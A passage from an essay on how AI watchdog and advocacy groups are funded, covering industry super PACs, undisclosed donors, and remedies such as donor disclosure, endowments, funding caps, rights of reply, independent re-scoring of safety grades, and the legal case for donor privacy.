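The AI industry also pays for advocacy, much of it against regulation. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have given it $25 million, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) reports that the wider network has raised more than $125 million from a handful of AI investors. The center alleges that two of the network's super PACs used shell companies to hide how they spent their money.

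Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, doesn't have to name its donors. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, told Transformer that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them." Leading the Future denied that it or any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI. Leamer may have been thinking of the Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future, which he said funds his group. The Midas Project's rule covers executives as well as companies because of gifts like that.

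The same standard should apply to Build American AI as to Encode. If it argues that a state law conflicts with a federal one, readers can compare the two laws, but a prediction of how many jobs a law would destroy deserves less trust if readers can't see the calculation. Groups on both sides keep some or all of their donors private, so neither side can fairly treat the other's privacy as proof of bad faith.

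Secret funding does more damage when it changes who appears to support an idea. Members of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a Californian child safety group, were surprised to learn that OpenAI was funding it, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. The coalition's proposals might still be good for children, but an outsider would have mistaken its members for independent supporters, and the members couldn't have corrected that impression because they didn't know about the funding. O'Leary had demanded "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations," and OpenAI should have met that standard.

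### Remedies

#### Naming donors and refusing money

Naming large donors takes almost no effort and lets readers look for conflicts of interest that the group has missed. FLI's disclosures, for example, made it possible to trace nearly all its money to one source. However, the experiments suggest that readers will use this information crudely, and disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it.

A watchdog that refuses company money avoids the most obvious conflict, but it can still take money from the company's investors. Refusing that money too might exclude many of the people who give to AI safety. A sensible compromise would be to accept an investor's money but keep the investor out of decisions about the company they invested in. For example, Tallinn could leave the room whenever FLI's board discussed Anthropic, and FLI could record that he left.

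#### Endowments and caps

An endowment is money a group invests so that it can live on the returns. It protects a watchdog from donors who change their minds, but it is expensive. A group that spends $300,000 a year and withdraws 4 percent of its endowment annually would need $7.5 million, which is 150 times what the Midas Project had in late 2024. Three years' funding paid in advance would cost $900,000 and provide much of the same protection, and donors could still stop funding a group that did bad work.

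Some people would prefer to limit the share of a watchdog's funding that any one donor can give, which makes sense as a goal for an established group but not as a condition of trusting a new one. A cap of 20 percent would mean that a group had at least five donors and could survive the loss of one. But FLI's donors other than Lightcone gave only about $37,000 in 2025. If that had to be 80 percent of the total, FLI could have raised only $46,250, about a thousandth of what it spent. A small watchdog with one willing donor might have to close. The cap also wouldn't prevent all five donors from owning shares in the same company.

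#### Evidence, replies and replication

When readers can check a finding against published evidence, it largely doesn't matter who funded the work. For those findings, publishing the evidence works better than any rule about donors, but it has two limits. A whistleblower group can't publish its client's confidential messages, and a tracker that publishes all its evidence about OpenAI may still have ignored Google. A group can reduce the second problem by announcing in advance which companies and documents it will check, then publishing the results even when they are boring.

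A right of reply is a watchdog's promise to show a company its findings before publication and print the company's answer. It catches factual mistakes with little effort and can produce new information, as when Google told the Midas Project which model Deep Think ran on. It doesn't remove bias, since a hostile watchdog can print a reply and ignore it. The watchdog should set a short deadline, such as a week, so that a company can't delay publication by promising an answer.

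For grades, outside replication is the best remedy. SaferAI's grade for G42 would be a good place to try it, because SaferAI helped write the company's framework and then scored it on 65 criteria. An outsider could score the framework again without seeing SaferAI's marks. Suppose the two disagreed on 16 criteria. If SaferAI had been more generous on eight and stricter on eight, ordinary differences in judgment would explain the result. If it had been more generous on 14, the pattern would be unlikely to be luck, since 16 coin tosses give 14 or more heads only about once in 500 attempts.

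The outsider might just be a stricter marker, so they should also score a company that SaferAI had never advised. If SaferAI were equally generous to both companies, its relationship with G42 probably made no difference. Scoring both companies would cover 130 criteria in total and take perhaps a week or two, and readers would learn much more from the results than from another paragraph about SaferAI's funding.

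### The case for donor privacy

Full disclosure of donors would make it easier to punish people for supporting a watchdog. An engineer who gave $200 to the Midas Project might not want a future employer in the AI industry to know. In 1958 the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organization, to hand over its membership lists, because members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats. In 2021 the Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state's attorney general the names of their largest donors.

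Both cases were about demands from governments. Courts also give some protection against demands from private parties in lawsuits, and thezvi argues, in what he calls an amateur analysis, that OpenAI's request for all of Encode's funders violated that protection. No judge ruled on the request, so this remains an opinion. Even a promise to use names only in one lawsuit may not reassure a donor, because information from one case can be given to parties in another. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over testimony from the Musk case to its opponents in separate copyright suits.

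Privacy matters much more for the engineer who gives $200 than for a donor who supplies half the budget. A small gift gives the donor almost no influence, and publishing it would tell readers almost nothing. A watchdog could name everyone who gives more than 10 percent of its income and keep the rest private. For a watchdog with an income of $75,000, the threshold would be $7,500.

That would not rule out a rival splitting a large donation among many small donors, or a company's employees together supplying much of the money. An accountant could check the private list against the names of AI companies, their executives and their main investors, ask donors where they work, and publish only the totals. This could have answered most of OpenAI's legitimate question about Musk without giving OpenAI the names of unrelated donors. OpenAI might object that the watchdog would be choosing and paying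 its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. In a lawsuit, the judge could choose the accountant and make OpenAI pay.
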